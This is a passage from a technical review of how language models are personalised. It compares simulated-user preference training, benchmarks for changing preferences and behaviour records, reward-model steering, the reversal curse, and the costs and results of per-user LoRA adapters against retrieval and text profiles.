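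A list of $N$ choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256. In a variant of FSPO, the model first writes a description of the user from the choices, then answers using both the choices and the description.

The training data consisted of more than a million synthetic choices, which were often inconsistent at first. One simulated user might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and steakhouses in another, because the user's description did not mention diet. The researchers had a model add the missing details to the descriptions and label the choices again. This reduced the average uncertainty of a label from 0.64 nats to 0.13. A coin toss has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats, so many of the original labels must have been close to random.

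The largest test used 1,500 simulated users and general questions. An AI judge compared each method with the same 3-billion-parameter model answering without any information about the user:

| Information in the context | Special training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A few of the user's choices | None | 63.2% |
| A few of the user's choices | FSPO | 82.6% |
| The choices and the model's own description of the user | FSPO with descriptions | 90.3% |
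| The user's true description | None | 90.9% |

FSPO clearly improved the model's use of the choices. But a model without FSPO did just as well when given the true description of the user, because ordinary instruction training had already taught it to act on plain statements about a user. FSPO mainly taught the model to work out that description from the choices. A service that already stores "prefers short answers" as a note would probably gain less from such training than one that has only a record of clicks.

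Researchers still use simulated preferences because collecting human ones is expensive. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a strong model predicts how a user with a given profile would respond, and another model trains on these predictions.

### From simulated users to real ones

Most of the results above concern simulated users, including Lee and colleagues' human evaluation, in which people judged answers on behalf of invented users. A simulated user has a written description that an AI judge can check an answer against. Real people are less consistent and may not know what they want until they see it.

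Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 real participants. Each participant first chose between answers, and these choices went into the model's context. They then compared pairs of answers to new questions, 11 in all. They preferred the FSPO model's answer to the ordinary model's 68.2% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72.3% of the time. This is encouraging because the FSPO model had trained only on invented people. But neither of the other models had the participants' choices in its context. The study therefore shows that real people like answers fitted to their choices, but not how much of this an ordinary model could achieve by reading the same choices. The questions covered topics such as hobbies and travel, and the researchers deliberately left out politics and values.

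Persona tailoring was tested in a smaller trial, in which ten computer science students wrote three personas for each of 12 requests and rated the responses to their own personas. They rated the persona-trained model's responses as significantly better personalised than the other model's, and about as good at answering the question. Both models were given the personas in this trial, so it is better evidence that the training itself helps, although ten students are a narrow sample. Neither study followed people over weeks of normal use.

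### Unfamiliar and irrelevant preferences

A model trained to follow many kinds of preferences may still be given one unlike any of them. In Singh and colleagues' test on film and book reviews, FSPO with four examples won 78.4% of comparisons for simulated users from the training set and 71.3% for new users whose preferences fell between theirs. An entirely new kind of preference would probably be harder to follow.

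It can also be hard for a model to apply a familiar preference in a new setting. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created 100 synthetic users, each with ten preferences and three more that a reader could infer from those ten. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may well want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. The seven models they tested followed the inferable preferences less well than the original ones. All seven did better when the prompt included a sentence reminding them to consider the user's past preferences. With the reminder, five models scored higher on the inferable preferences than they had on the original ones without it, so these models could often make the inference but had not been doing so unprompted.

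The opposite mistake is to use a note that is irrelevant to the request. When asked to help a curry lover memorise the word "venality", Balepur and colleagues' model produced a mnemonic about "venom curry". Given the persona of a liar who wanted to mislead others, it wrote that global warming had been slowing. Deciding which preferences a model should refuse is partly a question of values, but the curry error came from a gap in the training data, where every persona was relevant to its request. Balepur and colleagues suggest adding irrelevant personas and teaching the model to disregard them. For the recipe, this means that some of the notes paired with each request should leave the best answer unchanged.

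### Long conversations and changing preferences

Even a familiar, relevant preference can lose its effect as other text accumulates. Guo and colleagues padded their users' histories with unrelated chat, from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000, and found that models followed the preferences less as the histories grew. Scores also fell when they kept the total length the same but moved more of the padding to the end, which put the preferences further from the question. Retrieving the five most relevant earlier turns helped most in the longest histories.

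Models can become less likely to follow a preference over the course of a single conversation. In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025), models given a preference only in their prompt acknowledged it in fewer than 20% of cases by the eighth turn, after unrelated discussion. Models with the preference edited into their weights kept acknowledging it at a high rate for all ten turns. *MMPB* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that handle both images and text, with general conversation weakening personalisation more than conversation related to the user.

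These results favour weights, because a preference stored there doesn't get further from the latest message as a conversation grows. However, a service can add Anna's notes again with every message, though this means processing a few more tokens. The reminders in Guo and colleagues' study suggest this would recover much of the loss.

Repeating a note of a user's preference does not help if the note is out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, some of whose preferences changed after a life event. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but mentions only the new job. The model has to pick the best of five answers, one of which suits the old preference and is wrong. The best of 25 models answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The questions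 are hard by design, since the benchmark includes only those that five models had got wrong without the history.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations did not help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, so they had trouble inferring the new preference even when the context contained all the evidence. Still, changed preferences explain only a small part of the errors. Across the original 25 models, accuracy averaged only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones.

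Li and colleagues also measured how often people's preferences change, by surveying 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants named six preferences that a planned event might affect, and rated them before and after it. In 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of these ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may come from people answering surveys inconsistently, but the result supports the premise that preferences change often enough that an assistant needs a way to keep up.

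### Working from records of behaviour

Many services hold records of what people do instead of statements about what they like. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on such records in *LUNAR*. They generated 12 weeks of app activity in clothing, food, housing and travel for each of 150 synthetic users, using anonymised logs from a commercial platform as a guide. They then wrote 300 requests, most of which needed evidence from more than one of these areas. GPT-5.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how much relevant information about the user they covered and how well they used it.

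With the full history in its context, the best model, Google's Gemini Flash, averaged 3.90. Four of the models show the main patterns:

| Model | Full history | Only the relevant records | Retrieval | Condensed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.60 | 3.27 | 2.68 | 2.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.42 | 3.12 | 2.40 | 2.20 |

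Every model scored higher when given only the relevant records, which removed the problem of finding them. But the best model still reached only 4.07, so part of the difficulty is combining and applying the evidence. Larger models did not always do better, as with the two Qwen models.

The two right-hand columns are closer to how the main assistants work. Retrieving the original records scored an average of 0.21 points higher than using a memory system that first condensed them into short facts, probably because condensing discards details that later matter. For the strongest models, though, both methods scored well below using the full history, which makes Altman's wish to put a whole life in the context look more reasonable, at least for now.

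The 19 models did not include any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading ones, so the score of 3.90 may well understate what was possible by August 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI judge's rankings agreed with people's 76.6% of the time. The judge also scored how intrusive the answers were. Models that personalised more tended to expose more of the user's behaviour, although Kimi K2.6 did fairly well on both measures.

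### Judging whether an answer suits someone

A program can test whether code runs, but often only Anna can tell whether an answer suits her, and she will not grade thousands of answers. The shortage of grades affects training as well as testing, because the training recipe needs a score $r(x,y,c)$ for every answer. One option is to train a personal reward model that predicts each user's choices. Researchers have usually evaluated these models by how often they pick the answer the user preferred.

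Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) checked in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* whether a higher score on this test leads to better answers. They kept the assistant's weights fixed and steered it with the reward model, adding a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each candidate token. To measure success without relying on another model to grade the answers, they had the assistant write titles for research papers from their abstracts, then counted the words each title shared with the one the paper's author had chosen.

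A more accurate reward model did not produce better titles. With a 7-billion-parameter assistant, one personal reward model picked the user's preferred title 65.6% of the time, and a reward model shared by all users did so 85.0% of the time. Steering with either gave almost the same overlap with the real titles, 45.97 and 45.96 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 45.46 without steering. Putting a few of the user's relevant past examples in the context raised the score to 48.90. This also worked best with a 3-billion-parameter assistant, but at half a billion parameters it did slightly worse than no personalisation, so the assistant has to be capable enough to learn from the examples.

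Rezk and colleagues also found a flaw in some earlier evaluations, which had used the same reward model to steer the answers and to grade them. One reward model rated the titles it had steered above the unsteered ones 99.8% of the time, although the steered titles overlapped slightly less with what the authors had written. The steering had found text that this reward model scored highly, without the assistant learning anything about the authors.

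Their study covers only token-by-token steering, and reward models may be more useful in other roles. Ma and colleagues built a test from pairs of answers that are both good in general, where only one meets the particular user's needs. Scores on the test predicted fairly well which reward models would help when choosing among several drafts or training an assistant. However, they graded the resulting answers with the same kind of personal criteria they had used to build the test, so some agreement was likely anyway. The top score, 75.94%, came from a model that had no information about the user, evidently because much of what these users wanted is what most people want.

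## What training can store: facts, average habits and case-by-case knowledge

A model trained to follow notes holds a general rule in its weights, while Anna's own preferences stay outside them. Developers could try to train in much more. How useful this is depends on the content, because even a perfectly trained model needs some information from the request.

| Content | Example | What the weights must encode | What the context must still supply |
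|---|---|---|---|
| Stable public fact | Walnuts are tree nuts | The fact, in a form the model can recall from differently worded questions | The question |
| Private fact about one person | Anna is allergic to nuts | A link from something that identifies Anna to her allergy | Something that identifies Anna as the person asking |
| Changing fact | The price of walnuts | The current value, with more training after each change | The new value, if it has changed since training |
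| General skill | Converting ounces to grams | The method | The quantity to convert |
| Average tendency | The usual length of a recipe | The default | Nothing beyond the request |
| Rule that depends on the situation | Leave out nuts if the reader is allergic | The condition and the response to it | Whether the condition holds |

A shared model can use Anna's allergy only if the input identifies her, so storing the allergy in its weights gains very little. The software would have to add something like "this is customer 48213" to her request, and it could just as easily add "allergic to nuts". That note takes no more space, and Anna can read and correct it. An identifier would save space only if the weights held far more about her than a note could. A separate adapter for Anna would need no identifier in the text.

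### Training on a fact and reading it

A model makes better use of even a stable public fact when the fact is in its context than when it has been trained on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) invented facts that no model could already know, then either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put the same facts in its context. The context held the whole dataset, except for the largest datasets, where it held an eighth.

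One dataset came from Berglund and colleagues, who had used it to demonstrate the "reversal curse", a model's failure to use a learned relation backwards. It describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the training examples, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, while others appeared in both orders. The test gave a description from the name-first group and four possible names, so guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always preferred names that had followed a description in training. With the data in its context, the same model was nearly perfect.

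The other tests gave smaller differences:

| Test | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing facts about fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples | Fine-tuning near zero, reading nearly perfect |
| Reversing comparisons between nonsense things | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Reading better, by a smaller margin |
| Combining two statements into a conclusion | 69 examples | Fine-tuning above chance, reading much better |
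| Questions about an invented system of 110 categories | 2,200 short documents | Reading moderately better overall, but hardly better on categories with only one stated fact |

In the system of categories, models could make some reversals after fine-tuning alone. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts help. A model that has learned that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, has another way to conclude that eagles are birds. They also found that a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, sometimes did worse when given the facts in context than when fine-tuned on them, so the advantage of context depends on how well the model can use it.

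For personalisation, a model's difficulty in combining statements probably matters more than its difficulty in reversing them. If a service trains an adapter on "Anna is allergic to nuts", the model should also avoid suggesting marzipan to her, which requires connecting her allergy with the fact that marzipan contains almonds.

### Why a learned fact runs in one direction

Ordinary training on "A is the director of B" raises $p_\theta(B \mid A, r)$, the probability that the model produces B when given A and the relation $r$. It does not train the model to produce A when given B, which depends on $p_\theta(A \mid B, r^{-1})$, where $r^{-1}$ is the inverse relation.

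Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether training a model to fill in hidden words can fix this. Models given ordinary next-word training scored near 0% on reversed facts. A model that reads in both directions, trained to fill in hidden words, reached 86.4% on the celebrities, and an ordinary language model trained with a similar technique reached 45.0%. Both fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for.

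The models also seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. Their internal representations of the two were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish such pairs from other pairs of facts, though a nonlinear link might still exist. If the two are stored separately, a developer who wants a model to recall a fact in both directions has to train it on both.

Some facts can't usefully be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a statement is a fair test only when the original fact supports the answer. "Anna is allergic to nuts" doesn't establish who is allergic to nuts, because many people are. An assistant usually starts from the person and needs the preference, and training on such a sentence teaches that direction. The reversal curse would matter more if Anna asked which of her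 friends was vegan and the training data contained only "Clara is vegan".

### Rephrasing and reasoning

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by first having a language model expand the data. The model rephrased and reversed individual sentences, and wrote out what followed from each document combined with the rest of the dataset. Fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as putting the original data in context on the celebrity test, and better in many of the other tests. It also helped with reworded questions about facts that the original data had stated directly. The expanded data contained no new information, but it spelled out conclusions that the model would otherwise have had to reach when answering.

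In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the approach with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain did not extend to a second set of facts that they had not expanded, on which the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. They then had the model reason at length before replying and rewarded it for correct answers, which taught it to recall related facts and combine them. On some tests, including combining two statements, it did about as well as when it could read the facts. The improvement carried over to facts on which the model had never practised such reasoning.

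Reversals remained much harder when the model had no other way to reach the answer. It could propose answers and check each against what it remembered, but its checks were unreliable, and it scored well below a model that could read the facts. The reasoning method works by writing recalled facts into the context, where the model can combine them.

A model may have stored a fact in training even if it answers a question about that fact wrongly. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained identically on the same new facts can differ in whether they later recall them, depending on which forms of request they had trained on before. Its experiments used tightly controlled data, and larger models may behave differently.

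### Habits that come with the facts

Training on facts can also unintentionally change a model's average behaviour. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on 9,600 questions with short factual answers. Their scores fell by an average of 35 percentage points on four general tests that require writing an answer, but changed by no more than three points on a multiple-choice test that measures only which option the model assigns the highest probability.

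The models had kept most of their knowledge, but they now answered in a sentence, left out their working and failed to follow formatting instructions. Across 60 fine-tuned versions, those whose answers had shortened most tended to lose the most ability to follow instructions. Training evidently instils average tendencies easily. An adapter trained on short factual statements about Ben might give him short answers, although he prefers long ones.

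In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on facts new to them gave more false answers to other questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets this as forgetting, in which learning the new facts disrupts recall of old ones. According to research reviewed by Hou, Zhang and colleagues in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), some apparent forgetting is recoverable because the model retains the knowledge but no longer performs the task correctly. The 2024 result is therefore a warning about how developers train models, but only weak evidence that weights cannot store new facts.

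### Averages and individual cases

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, draws a distinction between marginal knowledge, which holds on average across situations, and conditional knowledge, which depends on the situation. If $f(s)$ is the best adjustment to make in situation $s$, it has two parts:

$$f(s) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[f(s)]}_{\text{marginal}} + \underbrace{f(s) - \mathbb{E}_s[f(s)]}_{\text{conditional}}.$$

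Suppose Anna wants 100-word answers at the stove and 500-word answers at her desk, and splits her time equally between them. The marginal part of her preference is the average, 300 words, and the conditional part is the length she wants in each place. A model that used only the average would be off by 200 words every time. Tu proposes that training moves the marginal part into the weights, and that the conditional part belongs in context.

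The evidence comes from a simulated robot arm, not user preferences, so it applies to Anna only by analogy. A vision-language model with 31 billion parameters controlled the arm and tried to bring its tip within 5 cm of a cube. After each attempt, the model wrote a lesson. At the start of a new attempt, the software retrieved lessons from similar past attempts, along with the opening camera image of each. The model succeeded in 49.3% of attempts with this memory and 22% without it.

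Tu then trained four adapters for the same model on the moves it had made while using its memory. There were 992 moves to copy and 1,799 to avoid. The adapters differed only in the text that accompanied the moves in training, which could include the model's reasoning, the gist of the retrieved lessons, both or neither. Each adapter then made 100 attempts without retrieval and 100 with it:

| Text added to the moves in training | Successes without retrieval | Successes with retrieval |
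|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Reasoning and lessons | 26 | 53 |
| No adapter | 22, from other starting positions | 48 |

Adding reasoning and lessons to the training data gained 1 percentage point over training on moves alone. Adding retrieval to the adapter trained with reasoning gained 34 points, with the weights unchanged. Tu had not registered this comparison in advance, and it starts from the weakest adapter. The registered comparison, 49 successes against 26, gives a difference of 23 points. In later runs, with predictions registered beforehand, retrieval also added 27 to 36 points to the other three adapters. With retrieval, the model did about as well without an adapter as with one.

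The 1-point result is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to +13 points. With 100 attempts for each adapter, a difference had to exceed 14 points to count as significant, so the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the 10-point gain it was designed to detect. Tu acknowledges this flaw and withdraws the claim that training had put the memory into the weights, but does not claim to have refuted it. The control adapter had also trained on moves made with the help of memory, so the comparison measures what the reasoning and lessons added to those moves, not everything that memory-guided training might achieve.

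To see what the adapters had learned, Tu examined the first move of each attempt. Without memory, the original model aimed on average about 10.6 cm to one side of the arm's starting point. With memory this fell to about 7.1 cm, and all four adapters averaged 7 to 8 cm. Retrieval reduced the average to 3.2 cm and made the moves vary more between attempts. Variation alone could be noise, but in the later runs the first moves with retrieval also tracked the correction each starting position required. None of the adapters did this without retrieval.

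This is consistent with the adapters having learned an average correction and retrieval supplying the individual ones, but the analysis was exploratory. By the third move, two of the adapters made adjustments that correlated significantly with those made under retrieval. These two adapters may have learned some conditional knowledge, or they may just have been responding to the same cube.

The large effect was found on only one task. A second task, with a goal for each arm, gave a weaker result. Retrieval raised the scored arm's successes from 14 to 20 in 100, with a confidence interval for the gain of −4.5 to +16.4 points. The store held only 100 lessons, compared with 547 for the first task, and most of the attempts that retrieval turned from failure into success began close to the goal.

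### Knowledge that recurs

*Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) found a less clear-cut division in agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping. The paper sorts each agent's past experience into four kinds. Locators record where a button or field is, and procedures are short sequences of steps. State facts are conditions that must hold before an action will work. Lessons pair a failed action with one that succeeded in its place.

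The researchers supplied the same items either as retrieved notes or as training data for an adapter, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also measured two properties of each kind before any training. Recurrence is how often an item comes up in unrelated tasks in the same app. State dependence is how much its usefulness relies on the app being in the same state as before, with 0 meaning not at all. The last column gives the success rate with weights minus the rate with context, in percentage points, on the main test:

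| Kind of experience | Recurrence | State dependence | Advantage of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Lessons | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
| State facts | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Procedures | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

From these measurements, Wu and colleagues fitted a rule that puts an item in the weights if

$$11.29\,r - 5.73\,\kappa - 1.28 > 0,$$

where $r$ is recurrence and $\kappa$ is state dependence. Fitted without one family of models, the rule predicted the better place for that family's items every time, in 24 cases overall. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the 24 cases are the same four kinds of experience repeated across three models and two test environments. Still, putting each kind where the rule assigned it raised success on the main test to between 30.5% and 34.8%, depending on the model. Using only context or only weights gave between 27.3%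 and 29.6%.

The phone agents' results for lessons seem to contradict the robot study, where lessons helped only in context. Tu suggests that the phone agents' lessons may have been general rules, which would make them marginal knowledge. The measurements don't fit this well, because lessons depended on the state of the app almost as much as state facts did. The two differed more in how often they recurred. The lessons' advantage was also small and often statistically uncertain, and the researchers trained them by a different method from the other three kinds of knowledge.

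A further experiment supports recurrence as the explanation. When Wu and colleagues copied every procedure eight times in the training data, the average advantage of context over weights fell from 4.2 points to 0.8, and one model did better with the procedures in its weights. Procedures had done badly in the weights partly because each appeared too rarely in the training data. The notes depended on good matching, and they lost most of their benefit when the software retrieved them by the wording of the task without checking the state of the app.

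Anna's preference for grams is like a locator, because it comes up in every recipe and hardly depends on the situation. She wants short answers only when she is cooking, so that preference is more like a state fact.

The same study shows why facts that change are poorly suited to storage in weights. Wu and colleagues trained agents on one version of some apps and tested them on the next. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points compared with no training, while up-to-date notes alone raised it by 3.3. Agents with both did 2.7 to 12.7 points worse than agents with the notes alone. Correct notes do not fully cancel outdated training, so if Anna gave up a preference that her adapter had absorbed, updating her notes might not be enough.

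### Whether weights can hold conditional knowledge

Tu's more general claim, that weights can only approximate a conditional function with a constant, is false if taken literally. Language models learn in training to match verb endings to the subject and to translate the same word differently in different sentences. A rule such as "be brief if this user wants brevity" is also conditional knowledge stored in the weights.

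An adapter is not limited to a constant either. If a layer of the model multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, LoRA adds two small trained matrices $A$ and $B$, and the output becomes

$$Wh + BAh.$$

The matrices are the same for every request, but $h$ depends on the text the model is reading, so the adapter's contribution does too. A small adapter may be unable to represent a complicated rule, which Tu lists as a possible reason for the result with the robot.

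*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) directly demonstrates that a model can learn a conditional rule for using facts already in its weights. The model had learned several attributes of each of many subjects, but could not infer from examples in its context which attribute to supply. After fine-tuning on some of the subjects, it could do this for the others as well.

Conditional knowledge does need more data. Suppose the best adjustment differs between $K$ situations, and training provides $n$ examples spread evenly among them, each with random error of variance $\sigma^2$. An estimate of the overall average has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. A separate estimate for each situation uses only $n/K$ examples, so its error is $K\sigma^2/n$. If the true adjustments have variance $\tau^2$ across the situations, separate estimates are better only when

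$$\tau^2 > \frac{(K-1)\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With ten situations, the threshold is $0.009\sigma^2$ for 1,000 examples and $0.45\sigma^2$ for 20, so with 20 examples the differences between situations have to be much larger before they are worth learning. A neural network can often learn them from fewer examples, because what it learns in one situation may carry over to similar ones. But an adapter trained on a few examples from one person is still likely to learn an average first.

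A developer training a shared model has far more data than one user's history contains. The model can thoroughly learn that people with nut allergies should avoid nuts, because the rule appears in many texts. Anna's preference for short answers at the stove and long ones at her desk appears only in her own history, which might contain three examples of it.

Context can hold a rule like that after a single example, if someone or something writes it down. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated banking requests. After each attempt, an AI agent with fixed weights wrote one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", and could search its rules later. With feedback only on whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent that could search only the bank's policy documents. The ratio rose to 2.6 when it also received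 the correct steps after a failure. The researchers work for a company that makes the memory system. The agent attempted every request four times, so some of the gain came from remembering the solution to the same request. The study did not test whether training on the same corrections would have worked as well.

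## Separate weights for each user: methods, costs and test results

Notes work well for rules that someone can write down, such as "short answers at the stove". Ben's email style, or how harshly he tends to review a kettle, is harder to put into words. A service could instead try to train such habits into weights that it uses only for him.

### How a personal adapter works

LoRA leaves each large matrix $W$ that it adapts unchanged, and adds the product of two much thinner trained matrices:

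$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. But the adapter is less flexible, because $BA$ can shift the layer's output in only eight independent directions, whatever the input.

Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. The service then turns the user's history into examples. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Personalization*, turned each old email into a request for a subject line, with the real subject line as the correct answer. Tweets contain no such question and answer, so they gave the model the first part of each tweet and trained it to write the rest. If $D_u$ is the set of examples from user $u$,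 training looks for the adapter

$$\Delta_u = \arg\min_{\Delta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_u} -\log p_{\theta+\Delta}(y \mid x),$$

while the shared weights $\theta$ stay fixed. In other words, it looks for the small change that makes the user's own past text most probable. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, named this approach One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

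The service can add Ben's adapter, $BA$, to $W$ before he sends a request, which takes no extra time per token but reserves that copy of the model for him. Or it can compute the adapter's contribution separately, which takes slightly more work but lets one copy of the model serve many people at once.

### What a billion adapters would cost

Take a model with 32 layers, and apply rank 8 to four matrices of this size in each layer, or 128 in all. The adapter then has

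$$128 \times 8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 8{,}388{,}608$$

parameters. At two bytes each they take up 16.8 MB, and a billion users would need 16.8 petabytes. An 8 KB text profile for each user, which is room for about 1,300 words, would take 8 terabytes, some 2,000 times less.

Still, 16.8 MB is about the size of a few phone photographs, so storage alone would not stop a large company. Training is the bigger expense. Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters for a model with 11 billion parameters, and their experiments took over 10,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s, or about 16 minutes per adapter. At that rate, training a billion adapters would take 30,000 of these processors a year. Newer chips are faster, but the company would have to retrain every adapter whenever it replaced the shared model, because an adapter works only with the weights it was trained with. It would also have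 to check the adapted models, since further training can weaken their safeguards.

A text profile needs no training, but an 8 KB one adds about 2,000 tokens for the model to process with each request.

### Generating, sharing and editing weights

One way to avoid training an adapter for every user is to train a second network that produces adapters. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called Profile-to-PEFT. Software summarises the user's history and adds a few past items relevant to the request. Another model condenses this text into a list of numbers, from which the second network computes $A$ and $B$ for every layer. The second network learns from many people's histories to produce adapters that predict what each person wrote next.

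Adding a new user then requires no training, and generating an adapter this way was 33 times faster than training one. The service can keep the user's profile as text and generate a new adapter whenever the text changes. This removes one of the main objections to personal weights, although the adapter can reflect only the information left after condensing.

Another approach is to share parts of adapters between users. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes PER-PCS, which assembles a new user's adapter from pieces of other users' adapters. Other methods train modules for groups of similar users or merge finished adapters, according to *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026).

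For a single fact, a developer can edit the weights directly. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* represents a preference as a subject, a relation and an answer, $(s, r, o)$, and changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer $o^*$. For someone with a peanut allergy, for example, the subject is "restaurants" and the new answer is "peanut-free". One method, ROME, finds the layer that seems to hold an association and makes a small change there. ROME worked on direct questions but failed when the researchers rephrased them or asked for a recommendation. Training each edit on several synonyms helped, and three synonyms gave most of the benefit of nine.

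These edits outlasted a preference stated once at the start of a conversation, but the study did not compare them with retrieval. Each user still needs separate weights, because editing the shared model would change its answers for everyone.

### Between weights and text

Some methods store information about a user as numbers that are neither ordinary text nor changes to the model's weights. The choice between weights and context depends mostly on whether the service has to train something for each person, because that determines how much data it needs and how quickly it can make a correction.

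A model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. A learned prefix consists of a few extra vectors, which training sets directly and the service places in front of the user's request. They take up room in the context, but they don't correspond to readable words, and changing a preference means training them again. A learned prefix is therefore closer to personal weights than to a text prompt. In the OPPU experiments, prefixes personalised less well than LoRA.

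Saved context states count as runtime context rather than weights. As a model processes a text, each layer computes two vectors for every token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. A service can save these vectors after the model has processed Anna's notes and load them for her next request. The model then answers as if it had just read the notes, without processing them again. But the vectors are large. In the example model they take $2 \times 4096 \times 32 \times 2$ bytes, or about half a megabyte, per token. A 2,000-token profile would need about 1 GB, some 60 times as much as the adapter. Many newer models use smaller vectors, which reduces this several-fold.

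Activation steering adds a vector $v$ to the model's internal state $h$ while it is working:

$$h' = h + \gamma v,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, build such vectors from a user's past exchanges. They run the model twice on the same old request and answer, once with other material from that user in the context and once with irrelevant material, and store the difference in its internal state. When a new request arrives, the software finds the most similar past exchanges and adds a combination of their vectors. Nothing needs training, and the system can use a new exchange as soon as it has computed the vectors. This makes steering closer to retrieval, except that nobody can read what the software retrieves.

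| What the service stores for each user | Size in the example model | Training for each user | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text profile | 8 KB | No | Yes |
| Saved states for that profile | About 1 GB | No | Only the original text |
| Steering vectors | 16 KB per past exchange, at one layer | No | No |
| Learned prefix of 20 vectors | 164 KB | Yes | No |
| LoRA adapter | 16.8 MB | Yes | No |

### Retrieval against adapters

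Most direct comparisons use LaMP, a benchmark of seven tasks in which each item comes with one person's past documents. The tasks include choosing which of two papers a researcher cited, predicting someone's star rating from their review, and writing a subject line for someone's email.

Salemi and Zamani compared the two approaches on all seven tasks, using Google's FlanT5-XXL. The adapters used only the user's own history, and retrieval added four items from the same history to the input. Four of the tasks show the pattern, with the best version of each method:

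| Task | No personalisation | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cited paper (accuracy) | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Tagging a film (accuracy) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Predicting a rating (average error in stars) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Writing an email subject (word overlap, out of 100) | 33.5 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 |

Averaged over all seven tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. The retrieval system chose a search method for each request, but the result does not depend on that choice. Simple keyword search still reached 62.6% on the citation task.

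The adapters probably did badly because they had little data to train on. The average history ranged from 16 tweets to 205 news articles, and on five of the seven tasks adapters were more likely to help users with longer histories. Retrieval tended to be less likely to help these users, perhaps because the right item is harder to find in a larger collection. But more data did not help with paper titles. In 17 of the 18 cases where performance fell, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in their history, so the adapter had trained largely on other people's writing.

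The OPPU study was more favourable, reporting that its adapters improved results on all seven LaMP tasks it used. But it tested the 100 users with the longest histories. In the rating task, these users had written 960 reviews on average, compared with 185 in Salemi and Zamani's test. Tan and colleagues also first tuned their base model, Llama-2-7B, on each task using other people's data, so the personal adapters did not have to teach the task itself.

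Even for these users, adding adapters to retrieval or to a written profile gave the best results. The adapter alone beat the best retrieval setting on only two of the seven tasks, going by the first measure reported for each. Its clearer win was on ratings, with an average error of 0.179 stars, compared with 0.214 for retrieval. How generously someone rates products is an average tendency, which adapters seem to learn most easily.

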